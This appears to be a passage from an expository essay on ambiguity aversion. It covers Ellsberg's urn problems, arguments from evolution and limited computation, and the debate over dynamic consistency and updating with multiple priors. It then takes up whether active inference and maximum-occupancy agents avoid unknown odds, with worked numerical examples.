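Robson and Orr (2021) use a similar model to argue that people invest less in the stock market than their caution elsewhere would suggest because the market's risks are shared. But selection of this kind needn't make everyone equally cautious. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, find that a population grows fastest when attitudes to shared risk vary. In the fastest-growing population, if the shared gamble is 2 or 4 offspring, the least cautious individuals have no aversion to shared risk and value the gamble at its average of 3, while the most cautious value it at its harmonic mean, about 2.67.

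### Agents with limited computation

A middle position is that a fully rational agent would have a single probability distribution and be neutral to ambiguity, but that an agent with limited computation may do better by avoiding unknown odds.

Such an agent has good reason to work with rough ranges. Suppose getting wet is 20 times as bad as carrying an umbrella. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 20% should take the umbrella, since it is worth carrying whenever the chance is above 5%. A more exact figure wouldn't help. If getting wet is only 7 times as bad, the threshold is about 14%, which falls inside her range. But the wrong choice would then leave her worse off on average by at most 0.4 times the burden of carrying the umbrella, so finding out which choice is right isn't worth much effort.

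A limited agent may also be wrong to copy a fully rational one, even when it knows what the rational one would do. A beginner at chess may know that a grandmaster would sacrifice the queen in a certain position, but if he can't work out the moves that follow, he should keep his queen.

Neither point explains why the agent should avoid unknown odds. To see why it might, suppose that in the earlier choice between black and red, an opponent has filled 30% of the urns and a friend 10%. Always betting on black earns 3.33 on average, and always betting on red earns 2.67. An agent that first found out who had filled each urn, and bet on red only when a friend had, would earn 3.67 minus the cost of investigating. If that cost is more than 1/3, the best policy is to avoid unknown odds. If it is lower, the agent should investigate instead of always avoiding them. And if friends had filled 30% of the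 urns and opponents 10%, always betting on red would earn 4.00, and the best simple rule would be to seek unknown odds.

The argument therefore holds only where unknown odds tend to be worse than they look and it is hard to find out which ones are. It is stronger where one bad bet can ruin the agent, and weaker where the agent can try unknown options often without losing much, because it can then learn from the results and keep the options that turn out well.

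Artificial minds could meet these conditions as easily as evolved ones. Every physical agent has limited computation, and a program that trades with strangers may face as many opponents as a person does. If the argument is right, many artificial agents would be averse to ambiguity, but agents with equally limited computation and fewer opponents would do better without that aversion.

More computing power wouldn't necessarily make an agent less wary, since its opponents might have more too. Even a fully rational agent would refuse to bet on red if an opponent were about to fill the urn, though not out of ambiguity aversion. But more computing power should remove the habit of avoiding unknown odds when the agent could easily find out that nobody has tampered with them.

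Limited memory might also give an agent a reason to dislike open questions. Twenty unanswered yes-or-no questions have over a million possible combinations of answers, and each answer halves that number. An agent with limited memory might therefore want even answers that won't affect its choices, to have fewer possibilities to track. But it could save just as much memory by forgetting those questions, so limited memory gives it a reason to stop thinking about them, but not always a reason to answer them.

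## Whether avoiding ambiguity costs an agent over time

Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, but someone who rejects that principle won't see this as a problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein look for problems that she would have to admit. They argue that if she learns something about the ball before she finishes choosing, she will let irrelevant costs affect her choices, end up with less money whatever happens, or turn down free information.

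Their agent follows the maxmin rule. She knows that the urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, and she considers every split between red and yellow possible. As before, she values a bet that pays 10 at 10/3 if it is on black, 0 on red, 10/3 on "black or yellow" and 20/3 on "red or yellow".

### One piece of news and two plans

Suppose someone draws a ball and tells an agent whether it is yellow. If it is, she gets a fixed prize. If it isn't, she bets on either black or red and wins 10 if she is right.

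Her best plan depends on the yellow prize. If the prize is 0, her two plans amount to ordinary bets on black and on red, so she should plan to bet on black. If the prize is 10, the plans amount to bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", so she should plan to bet on red.

Now she hears that the ball isn't yellow. She can no longer win the yellow prize, so she faces the same choice in both problems. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses this pair of problems to show that two attractive properties conflict. *Consequentialism* requires her choice to depend only on what can still happen and what she can still win, so she must pick the same colour in both problems. *Dynamic consistency* requires her to carry out the plan she judged best before the news, so she must pick black in one problem and red in the other. A Bayesian never has this conflict,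 because her preference between black and red doesn't depend on what yellow would have paid.

The maxmin agent's simplest response to the news is *prior-by-prior updating*, which applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in her set. If the urn has no red balls, a ball that isn't yellow must be black. If it has 80 red balls, the chance of black is 40/120, or 1/3. The probability of black therefore ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of red from 0 to 2/3. A bet on black is now worth 10/3 and a bet on red is worth 0, so she bets on black in both problems, which departs from her plan when the yellow prize is 10.

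### A later bet that depends on an earlier price

For the charge about sunk costs, Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that the agent can keep to her plans. Before the draw, she may pay a price S to raise the yellow prize from 0 to 10. Her plans have these values:

| Plan | S = 3 | S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then bet on red | 11/3 | 8/3 |
| Pay, then bet on black | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | 10/3 | 10/3 |
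| Don't pay, then bet on red | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 3, she pays, and if the ball isn't yellow, she bets on red. At a price of 4, she doesn't pay, and she bets on black. Her bet changes from red to black when the price rises above 10/3, although by the time she bets, the price can't affect what she gains by being right. Economics teachers tell their students to ignore costs they can't recover, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she should be embarrassed to break this rule.

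"Sunk cost" is a misleading name for what happens here. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, points out that the price only determines which plan is best at the start. If raising the prize cost nothing, she would still plan to bet on red with the higher prize and on black with the lower one. Fining her 3 and giving her nothing in return would lower the value of every plan by 3, so it would not change her bets. Unlike someone who finishes a bad meal because he has paid for it, she is affected by the prize she would have won if the ball had been yellow.

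A fine can also change an agent's choice under other rules for ambiguity aversion. Suppose an agent follows the smooth model with a square root, and a bet pays 200 or 100 depending on which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. She values the bet at about 146, so she prefers it to a sure 126. If a fine takes 100 from every payoff, she values the bet at 25 and prefers the sure 26. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that agents like this take irrelevant costs into account almost by definition.

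### Paying for a plan and then dropping it

The charge that an agent will lose money whatever happens applies to one who updates each prior separately and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Suppose she can either take a free bet on "black or yellow" or pay a fee of 1 for a bet that pays 10 if the ball is yellow and lets her choose between black and red if it isn't. She plans to pay the fee and then bet on red. She values this plan at 20/3 − 1 = 17/3 and the free bet at 10/3. But once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she switches to black.

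| | Black drawn | Red drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The free bet | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What she plans | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| What she does | 9 | −1 | 9 |

She ends up with 1 less than the free bet would have paid, whatever the colour of the ball. She would make the same mistake with any fee below 10/3, so she can lose almost 10/3 for certain.

This is a serious fault in any sense of "rational", and Siniscalchi treats such naivety as a form of limited rationality. But the fault depends on poor foresight as well as ambiguity aversion. If the agent had known she would switch to black, she would have taken the free bet.

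### Paying not to know

An agent who foresees her later choices can be charged with refusing information. Suppose the yellow prize is 10 and the agent may choose whether to hear if the ball is yellow before she bets. If she stays ignorant, she bets on "red or yellow", which is worth 20/3 to her. If she listens, she knows she will bet on black whenever the ball isn't yellow, so in effect she will hold a bet on "black or yellow", worth 10/3. She would therefore give up to 20/3 − 10/3 = 10/3 to stay ignorant.

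Half the value of her bet is a lot to pay to avoid learning a true and relevant fact. A Bayesian who expects as many red balls as yellow would pay nothing, since both bets are worth 20/3 to her whether or not she learns the fact. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find the refusal especially strange because the usual reason for introducing ambiguity is that the agent lacks reliable information. We might expect such an agent to value information more than a Bayesian does.

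### Planning around one's later self

Siniscalchi defends the agent who looks ahead. No theory can fully combine consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and the freedom to describe any attitude to ambiguity. He keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency, so his agent chooses the best plan among those she will carry out.

He denies that she is averse to information. If she listens, a later self with different preferences will decide about the bet. An agent who prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 2 may want the higher average rather than the risk. Similarly, an agent who refuses news may only want to protect her plan. If she could bind herself to any plan, information could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it. This is close to the reasoning behind Good's theorem, but it doesn't require a single probability distribution.

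He adds that the news in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example would be useless even to an agent who could commit to a plan, and changes the example to make it useful. In his version, she must choose between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on red alone if she doesn't get the news. With the news, she can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red if it isn't, which amounts to a bet on "red or yellow". If she can commit to a plan, the news raises the value of her best plan from 10/3 to 20/3. If she can't, she will bet on black when the ball isn't yellow, so the news is worth nothing to her and she has no reason to pay to avoid it.

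Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already considered the comparison with other people who bind themselves. A smoker who flushes away her cigarettes protects herself from an urge she can't reason away, and a player in a game may bind herself to influence an opponent. The ambiguity-averse agent has neither an addiction nor an opponent. Her later preference comes from a way of thinking about the urn that they argue she could change.

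Siniscalchi answers that she has already had the chance to reconsider her preferences. He accepts their test, under which a choice is rational if it survives reflection. He assumes that she has reflected on both her earlier and later preferences and kept them. Others may find the result embarrassing, but he writes, "I, for one, do not." He also sees no objective way to distinguish the urge to smoke from the disposition to bet on black, since both arise in the brain.

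This answer makes the test rather weak, because almost any combination of preferences could pass it if the person didn't mind the consequences. Siniscalchi rules out only preferences that are circular or that lead to less in every state. But by the values she holds at the start, the agent who pays to avoid the news would be 10/3 better off if she could listen and still bet on red. She therefore has a reason to become someone who keeps to such plans, if she can do so at a cost of less than 10/3.

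Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't extend to the plausible existing decision rules for agents with imprecise probabilities, and that much depends on how the agent handles a series of choices. They find it compelling that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs, but also that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. To reduce the conflict, they prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require her to.

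Under Bewley's rule, an agent prefers one act to another only if it is better under all her distributions. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, she has no preference between black and red, because some compositions favour black and others favour red. She can therefore listen to the news and still carry out her plan to bet on red. The maxmin agent who updates each prior separately can't, because her rule requires her to bet on black. But Bewley's agent gives up a complete ranking of her options, so her preferences don't always determine what she should do.

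### Dropping the distributions that cause the reversal

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. When news arrives, their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of her distributions, chosen so that her original plan still looks best.

Suppose she has paid 3 for the higher yellow prize and planned to bet on red, and then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If she ignores every composition with fewer than 20 red balls, the lowest probability of red is 20/60, or 1/3. The lowest probability of black is also 1/3, so she is willing to bet on red. If she hadn't paid, she would have planned to bet on black, and she wouldn't have to ignore any composition.

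Hanany and Klibanoff show that keeping one composition, 40 red balls and 40 yellow, for both problems won't always work. Their agent considers only compositions with 30 to 50 red balls, and a winning bet pays 1. They add an option that pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red, and leave the yellow prize at 0 or 1. This doesn't change her best plans. But to keep preferring black to the new option when the yellow prize is 0, she must drop every composition with more than 35 red balls. To keep preferring red to it when the yellow prize is 1, she must drop every composition with fewer than 45, so she can't keep any composition in both cases.

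Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent's view of the urn now depends on a prize she can't win. She has the same evidence in both cases, yet she considers an urn without red balls possible in only one of them. They would ask why, if her original set represented her real uncertainty, she can throw out part of it whenever keeping that part would make her abandon her plan.

They also find the rule circular. An agent usually updates her beliefs to find out what to do, but here she needs to know what she planned to do before she can update. The rule gives her no guidance except to stick to the plan. A Bayesian can wait for the news and work out the best choice only for the situation that arises, which may save a huge amount of calculation when there are many possible situations. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, later gave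 updating algorithms that they describe as easy to implement. But the algorithms still use the original plan or the full set of options, so they don't fully answer this objection.

Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings and gives an example in which the same news removes all of an agent's ambiguity in one case but not in another. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red and the rest are yellow. As before, the agent hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red, this time for a prize of 1. If yellow pays 1, both plans are worth 2/3, so she may plan to bet on red. To carry out this plan, she must drop every composition except the one with 30 balls of each colour, which gives black and red known, equal odds. If yellow pays 0, she plans to bet on black and keeps every composition, so the odds remain unknown.

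This makes it harder to defend ambiguity aversion as a response to having little evidence, because a prize the agent can no longer win gives her no information about the urn.

### Changing the set before the news

An agent could also avoid reversals by starting with a different set of distributions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss a model by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who identified a condition on the set called *rectangularity*. A set is rectangular if combining the probability of an event from one distribution with the probabilities given that event from another always produces a distribution in the set. An agent with such a set can update each distribution separately without abandoning her plans.

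The set for the urn meets the condition when the agent learns whether the ball is black, but not when it learns whether the ball is yellow. If the urn has no red balls, the ball has a 1/3 chance of not being yellow. If it has 80 red balls, a ball that isn't yellow has a 1/3 chance of being black. Combining the two gives black a probability of 1/9, which is impossible because exactly a third of the balls are black.

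If we add every missing combination, the probability of black ranges from 1/9 to 1. The agent now values "red or yellow" at 0, because her set includes a distribution under which the ball is certainly black. "Black or yellow" is still worth 10/3, so she no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. Her choices are now consistent, but only because she treats known odds as unknown.

Epstein and Schneider's model can instead keep the set unchanged and apply only to news that causes no reversals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a theory of rational choice should also cover how an agent ought to choose after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. This seems right, since such news is ordinary.

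### Fixing the whole policy in advance

The agent could also choose once and never reconsider. Before any news arrives, she lists her possible policies, each specifying what she will do in every situation. She picks the policy with the highest worst-case value and follows it. If the yellow prize is 10, she listens to the news and bets on red. She has no reason to pay to avoid the news, and no other available policy would have given her more in every state.

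Such an agent need not behave like a Bayesian. Suppose a bent coin has between a 40% and a 60% chance of landing heads. One ticket pays $1.10 on heads, another pays $1.10 on tails, and each costs 50 cents. At worst, each ticket loses 6 cents on average, so the agent refuses either one if it is the only one offered. Now suppose a fair coin decides which ticket she will be offered. The policy of buying whichever ticket comes up earns 5 cents on average, whatever the bent coin's chance of heads, so she adopts it. An agent who reconsidered after the fair coin landed would refuse the ticket, and would pay up to 5 cents not to see the fair coin before deciding.

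In any one problem where the agent can randomise, some policy with the best worst case is also best under a single distribution in her set, so someone who watched only that problem might take her for a Bayesian. But the distribution can change from one problem to the next. A Bayesian refuses the heads ticket only if she gives heads a probability of at most 5/11, and refuses the tails ticket only if she gives heads a probability of at least 6/11, so no single distribution justifies both refusals. The agent with a fixed policy refuses each ticket when she knows it is the only one she will get, so she is still averse to ambiguity.

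She will show less of this aversion if her policy covers many bets that hedge each other, as the two tickets do. She buys the ticket if she fixes her policy before the fair coin lands, but refuses it if she fixes her policy afterwards, even though her evidence about the bent coin is the same.

### Carrying credit from what didn't happen

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets an agent keep her plan while updating step by step. It concerns learning agents whose surroundings are too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Such an agent has a set of hypotheses and uses a form of the maxmin rule.

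Ordinary updating discards the yellow case and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. An infra-Bayesian agent first leaves them as they were, and gives each distribution a credit for what she would have earned, on average, from the yellow case. Suppose the yellow prize is 10 and the ball isn't yellow:

| Red balls in the urn | Credit from yellow | Total if she bets on black | Total if she bets on red |
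|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 10.00 | 6.67 |
| 40 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 80 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

If the urn has no red balls, for example, it has 80 yellow ones, so the credit is 10 × 80/120. Betting on black adds 10 × 40/120, and betting on red adds nothing. Across all possible urns, the lowest total is 3.33 for black and 6.67 for red, so she bets on red, as planned. If the yellow prize is 0, every credit is 0. The lowest total is 3.33 for black and 0 for red, so she bets on black. The theory also rescales the totals, but this doesn't change their order.

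Red remains the better bet because of the credit. An urn with no red balls is bad for a bet on red, but it would have given her a good chance of winning the yellow prize. Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, she keeps all her distributions and doesn't need to start from a finished plan for the current choice. But she does need to know what she would have earned in the yellow case and, if that case had involved a further choice, what she would have chosen.

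Her method also gives up consequentialism, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's question about the lost prize applies to her too. She can answer that she is still judging her policy as a whole, and that betting on red is part of a policy with a known 2/3 chance of winning. This answer is coherent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities matter.

### Irrational or only unusual

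Of the agents considered here, only the naive one is sure to lose money. Whatever her attitude to ambiguity, she would want to act differently if she knew what she would do later.

Giving up dynamic consistency is harder to judge. The agent with foresight who pays 3 to avoid the news doesn't end up with less in every state, because if the ball is red she gets 7, whereas she would have got nothing if she had listened and bet on black. But the payment is still a cost by her own standards, and she could avoid it if she could keep to her plan. Planning around her later choices is sensible if she can't bind herself, but if she can do so cheaply, continuing to pay for ignorance looks like a mistake.

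An agent who gives up consequentialism behaves more strangely but loses less. Two agents can have the same evidence about an urn and the same bets on offer, yet choose different colours because one of them could earlier have won a prize if yellow had been drawn. Neither loses anything by the standard she used when she made her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this irrational because the lost prize is irrelevant, but an agent who judges whole policies denies that it is irrelevant. Their examples don't show that she fails to achieve what she set out to do. She does, however, need a reason for judging whole policies, and having little evidence about the urn doesn't give her one.

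## Whether surprise minimisers avoid ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense

In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, an agent that uses the standard score from active inference prefers the urn with unknown odds. The theory ranks plans partly by how little "ambiguity" they involve, but it uses the word in a different sense from Ellsberg's. If agents that keep their surprisal low did prefer known odds, ambiguity aversion would have a basis that doesn't depend on axioms of choice.

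### Expected free energy

An agent can calculate its variational free energy only for observations it has already made. To compare plans, active inference uses *expected free energy*, a score for which lower is better. Let Q(s) and Q(o) be the hidden states and observations the agent predicts if it follows a plan, and let P(o | s) be the probability of an observation in a given state. The theory also writes the agent's goals as a probability distribution, C(o), which is high for the observations it wants. The score is then

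G = D[Q(o) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s) · H[P(o | s)], summed over the states s.

The first term is the *divergence from preferred outcomes*, which active inference calls "risk". It is zero if the agent expects to observe outcomes in exactly the proportions it prefers. The second term is the *observation ambiguity*, the entropy that observations would still have if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it expects.

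We can also write the same score as

G = −Σ Q(o) · ln C(o) − I, summed over the observations o.

Here the first term is low when the agent expects to see what it wants. The term I is the *expected information gain*, or how far the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs about the hidden state. It equals the entropy of Q(o) minus the observation ambiguity. The agent therefore both pursues a goal and seeks information, which is why *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) presents the score as a balance between exploiting and exploring.

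Suppose an agent wants to know whether a fuel tank is full or empty, thinks the two equally likely, and has no preference between the readings, so that C gives each a probability of one half. It can consult one of three gauges:

| Gauge | Divergence from preferred outcomes | Observation ambiguity | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always reads "full" | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
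| Reads at random | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The agent chooses the gauge that works. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), minimising observation ambiguity leads an agent to observations from which it can recognise what is happening. But minimising ambiguity isn't always enough. The stuck gauge's reading is perfectly predictable yet gives the agent no information, and the agent avoids that gauge only because of the first term.

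### The two urns

One option can have less observation ambiguity than another but more ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. Suppose an agent chooses one of two urns, draws one ball from it, and wins if the ball is red. One urn is known to be half red and half black. The other has an unknown share of red balls, and the agent considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent's preferred probability of seeing red is 0.9.

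Both urns give red a probability of one half, so the divergence from preferred outcomes is the same for both:

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511 nats.

The observation ambiguity differs between the urns. A draw from the known urn has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. For an urn with a share p of red balls, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is low when the urn is mostly one colour, and it averages exactly 0.5 nats over all values of p from 0 to 1. The table adds a third urn, which is equally likely to be all red or all black.

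| | Known to be half red | Any share of red | All red or all black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from preferred outcomes | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Observation ambiguity | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 1.204 | 1.011 | 0.511 |

The agent prefers the unknown urn to the known one by about 0.193 nats, and it ranks the third urn highest. Ellsberg's typical subject would rather bet on the known urn, so in the terms used for people, this agent is ambiguity seeking.

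The second form of the score explains why. Drawing a ball from the known urn gives no new information about its contents, while drawing one from the unknown urn gives 0.193 nats. A Bayesian who cares only about winning would be indifferent between the urns, because she can't use the information. The active inference agent values the information for its own sake.

The preference is fairly strong. With these goals, the agent would be indifferent between the unknown urn and a known urn with about 59% red balls. If it cared more about winning, with a preferred probability of red of 0.99, that figure would fall to about 54%. Many active inference models choose plans at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−G). Such an agent would pick the unknown urn about 55% of the time.

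### What the calculation assumes

The result depends on treating the urn's composition as the hidden state. If the hidden state were instead the colour of the ball about to be drawn, knowing it would remove any surprise from the observation, so the observation ambiguity would be zero for both urns and the agent would be indifferent between them. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) notes more generally that the ambiguity term appears only when the state is partly hidden. Composition is the natural choice, since it is what Ellsberg's subjects don't know, but the theory doesn't require it.

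What the agent sees also matters. If it never finds out the ball's colour, it learns nothing about either urn. In Ellsberg's single urn, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, an agent that sees the ball learns the same amount whichever bet it has made, so information gives it no reason to prefer one bet to another. If it is told only whether it has won, a bet on red or on "black or yellow" gives it about 0.1 nats of information about the urn. A bet on black or on "red or yellow" gives it none, because the chance of winning doesn't depend on the urn's composition. The agent would then choose red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which reverses both of Ellsberg's choices.

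Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent's goals are about observations. Some versions of the theory, including the one in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, allow goals about hidden states, which here would mean the urn's contents. Suppose there are 100 balls, and the agent's preferred distribution gives a half-red urn a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 100 compositions a probability of 0.001. The known urn then scores 0.80 and the unknown one 2.72, so the agent avoids the unknown odds. A programmer can therefore make an active inference agent choose as Ellsberg's subjects do, but only by giving it a preference for half-red urns.

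Other theories that use free energy or surprise also need an extra assumption to produce ambiguity aversion. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) uses free energy to describe agents whose thinking uses resources. It reproduces ambiguity aversion by allowing the agent some degree of "minimaxing", or giving extra weight to bad cases, much as the maxmin rule does. In *An economic decision-making model of anticipated surprise with dynamic expectation* (2021), an agent anticipates how surprised it will be at each stage, and the urn's possible compositions are treated as a stage before the draw. The agent can avoid or seek ambiguity depending on the function chosen for surprise, but it avoids the unknown urn over most of the range examined.

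### Whether the score follows from the free energy principle

The standard argument for expected free energy starts from the claim that everything about an agent, including how it chooses plans, must minimise free energy. The agent must therefore expect to choose plans that keep its future free energy low. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that this argument leaves the free energy of the future undefined, and they argue that expected free energy isn't the natural definition.

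Their alternative, the *free energy of the future*, keeps the form of variational free energy and averages it over the observations the agent predicts. It compares the agent's goals with what the agent will believe after each observation, whereas expected free energy uses what the agent believes beforehand. This change removes the reward for learning, because the free energy of the future equals expected free energy *plus* the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent using it would pursue its goals while exploring as little as possible, and that the reward for information in expected free energy is "present by construction".

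Adding the information gain back raises the unknown urn's score from 1.011 to 1.204, the same as the known urn's. An agent that used this score would be indifferent between the two urns.

They also compare both scores with surprisal. If we measure surprisal by the agent's preferred distribution, each urn has an expected surprisal of −0.5 · ln 0.9 − 0.5 · ln 0.1, which is again 1.204 nats. Expected free energy, unlike variational free energy, can be lower than surprisal. The unknown urn has a score of 1.011, below its expected surprisal, and it gets there by being informative. The agent that chooses it doesn't expect to be any less surprised. (If the agent's approximate beliefs are bad enough, the score can be above expected surprisal, but Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare.)

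Friston and colleagues accept that expected free energy "is not a bound" on surprisal. They derive it for systems whose internal states and actions aren't subject to random fluctuations, where the path with the least expected free energy is the most likely one. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* instead starts from agents that strive to reach a target distribution, given enough time. These derivations may justify expected free energy as a score for the systems they describe, but they need more assumptions than just that a thing persists.

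Millidge and colleagues still want agents that explore, so they propose a third score, the *free energy of the expected future*. It is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, taken over states and observations together. It includes the same reward for information as expected free energy but subtracts the observation ambiguity, so the agent also favours states in which it can't be sure what it will see. The unknown urn offers 0.193 nats more information and the known urn has 0.193 nats more observation ambiguity, so the two effects cancel and both urns score 0.511.

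### Adding the wish to learn

A later paper, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025), recovers expected free energy from ordinary variational inference by adding three factors, called *epistemic priors*, to the agent's model. One favours plans that leave the future state open, another favours states in which observations are predictable, and the third favours observations from which the agent can learn about the fixed parameters of its model. With these priors, the variational free energy of a set of plans equals their average expected free energy plus a complexity term that penalises changes in belief.

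This result helps engineers, who can then plan with the same methods they use for perception. It does less to show that agents must want to learn, because the priors are chosen to produce the score. The second prior weights each state by e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the observation in that state. If the state is the urn's composition, an all-red urn gets twice the weight of a half-red one, although the agent has no evidence that all-red urns are more common. In a revised version under the same title, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) describe these priors as necessary and sufficient for the information-gathering that distinguishes active inference from ordinary planning by inference.

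Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, shows what happens without such an addition. Expected free energy leaves the agent's predictions about observations out of one part of the formula. Including them gives a proper variational free energy, but the entropy of those predictions then exactly cancels the observation ambiguity. The result depends only on how the predicted observations compare with the preferred ones. The agent gives red a probability of one half for both urns, so the urns score the same.

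Kouw restores the wish to learn by requiring the agent to choose plans whose expected information gain reaches a set minimum. This constraint gives information a weight γ, which is as large as the constraint requires. If γ is 1, the agent behaves exactly as it would under expected free energy. If its goals already lead it to learn enough, γ is 0 and it has no separate wish to learn. The unknown urn's advantage is therefore 0.193 × γ, which can be zero or any positive amount.

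Kouw tested this on a grid where one of two goals held a reward and a cue at the end of a dead-end corridor revealed which one. In 200 trials, his agent always visited the cue and reached the right goal 84% of the time. An agent using ordinary expected free energy never visited the cue, because the detour delayed the goal too much, and it reached the right goal 45% of the time. When Kouw changed that agent's preferences to make losses count more heavily, it visited the cue in every trial and failed only once. So even though expected free energy includes a reward for learning, whether the agent visited the cue depended on the preferences its designer chose.

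Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, used a maze with a safe exit worth 0.33 and two riskier places, one worth 1 and the other −1. A cue revealed which was which but then sent the agent to a random location. Agents with no term for the value of learning didn't seek the cue. Agents with one still failed if they couldn't make their later moves depend on where they landed. A Bayesian who planned for what she would do after seeing the cue would visit it to get 1 instead of 0.33, so the result doesn't show that an agent needs to value information for its own sake. The agents that ignored the cue made plans that could depend on which place was good, as if they would find out without the cue.

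Surprise minimisation alone therefore makes an agent indifferent between the urns, and the usual additions make it prefer the one with unknown odds, so neither gives it a reason to prefer known odds.

### Agents that seek variety

Some researchers have built agents with nearly the opposite drive. Under the *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent has no preferred outcomes and no wish to learn. It tries to keep its future paths as varied as possible, by maximising the expected value of

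Σ γᵗ · (entropy of its action + β × entropy of the next state), summed over future times t.

In this formula, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and β sets how much the agent values variety in what happens to it, as well as in what it does. Kiefer (2025) notes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that, at first glance, this principle maximises surprisal while active inference minimises it.

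Such an agent looks for food when it is hungry, rather than behaving at random and soon dying, because starving would end the variety in its actions. A dead agent can only stay where it is, and an action it is certain to take has no entropy. A living agent with five equally likely moves gets ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, of entropy at every step.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compared the two kinds of agent on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and a meal restored up to 15 units, but an agent could hold no more than 30. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could see whether a source had food only by standing on it. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. The researchers varied how randomly it chose among plans.

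When it chose with little randomness, it stayed at one food source 99.8% of the time and lived for an average of 4,883 steps. Staying there kept it fed and also gave it clear observations, since the observation ambiguity was lowest at a source. When it chose more randomly, it explored more but died sooner, after 539 steps on average at the most random setting. The occupancy agent lived about as long as an active inference agent near that end of the range, but it used the grid differently:

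| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, similar lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The active inference agent travelled between the sources less often than the occupancy agent at every setting. A third agent, which sought control over its future observations, also settled near one source.

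Some of these figures depend on the penalty Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set for death. The active inference agent's stated preference against running out of energy implies a penalty of about 1,382, but they used 100 because the higher figure made the agent live much longer and explore much less. They also set β to 0, so the occupancy agent sought variety only in its own actions, not surprising events. It still fed itself, kept track of hidden food and explored, without any built-in drive to reduce uncertainty.

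Kiefer objects that such agents avoid death only because their designers model it as a state with no entropy. Physically, a dying creature breaks down into its surroundings, which increases entropy, so death should attract an agent that wanted entropy for its own sake. He concludes that the agent has a hidden constraint, since someone has to decide in advance what counts as the agent and its actions. This is a good objection to the idea that a love of variety alone explains life. But a designer also has to tell the active inference agent to avoid running out of energy, and these requirements don't make either agent impossible to build.

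An agent like this is a counterexample to the claim that anything able to keep itself going must want to reduce uncertainty, even though its world is small and artificial and more cautious agents live longer there. A defender of the free energy principle could still describe the agent as keeping its surprisal low, but that description also fits the agent that settles in one corner.

The occupancy agent's attitude to Ellsberg's urns depends on β. If β is 0 and winning doesn't affect its later options, it is indifferent. If β is 1 and the colour of each ball counts as part of the state, it is also indifferent for a single draw, since both colours are equally likely from either urn. If it must instead draw twice from the same urn, putting the ball back in between, the known urn offers 1.386 nats of variety, ignoring the discount, and the unknown urn offers 1.330, because the first ball gives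 some indication of the second. The agent therefore chooses the known urn, as most people do, but its reason is that the draws are harder to predict.

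## How common ambiguity aversion is in people and animals

When experimenters offer Ellsberg's bets in their usual form, a small majority of people choose the bet with known odds. That majority often disappears if the bet involves a loss or a small chance of winning. It is hard to regard ambiguity aversion as a mark of rational agency if many competent people don't have it.

### The standard experiment

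In *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) surveyed 40 experiments that used one of Ellsberg's urns. The share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 56.6% and a median of 58.5%.

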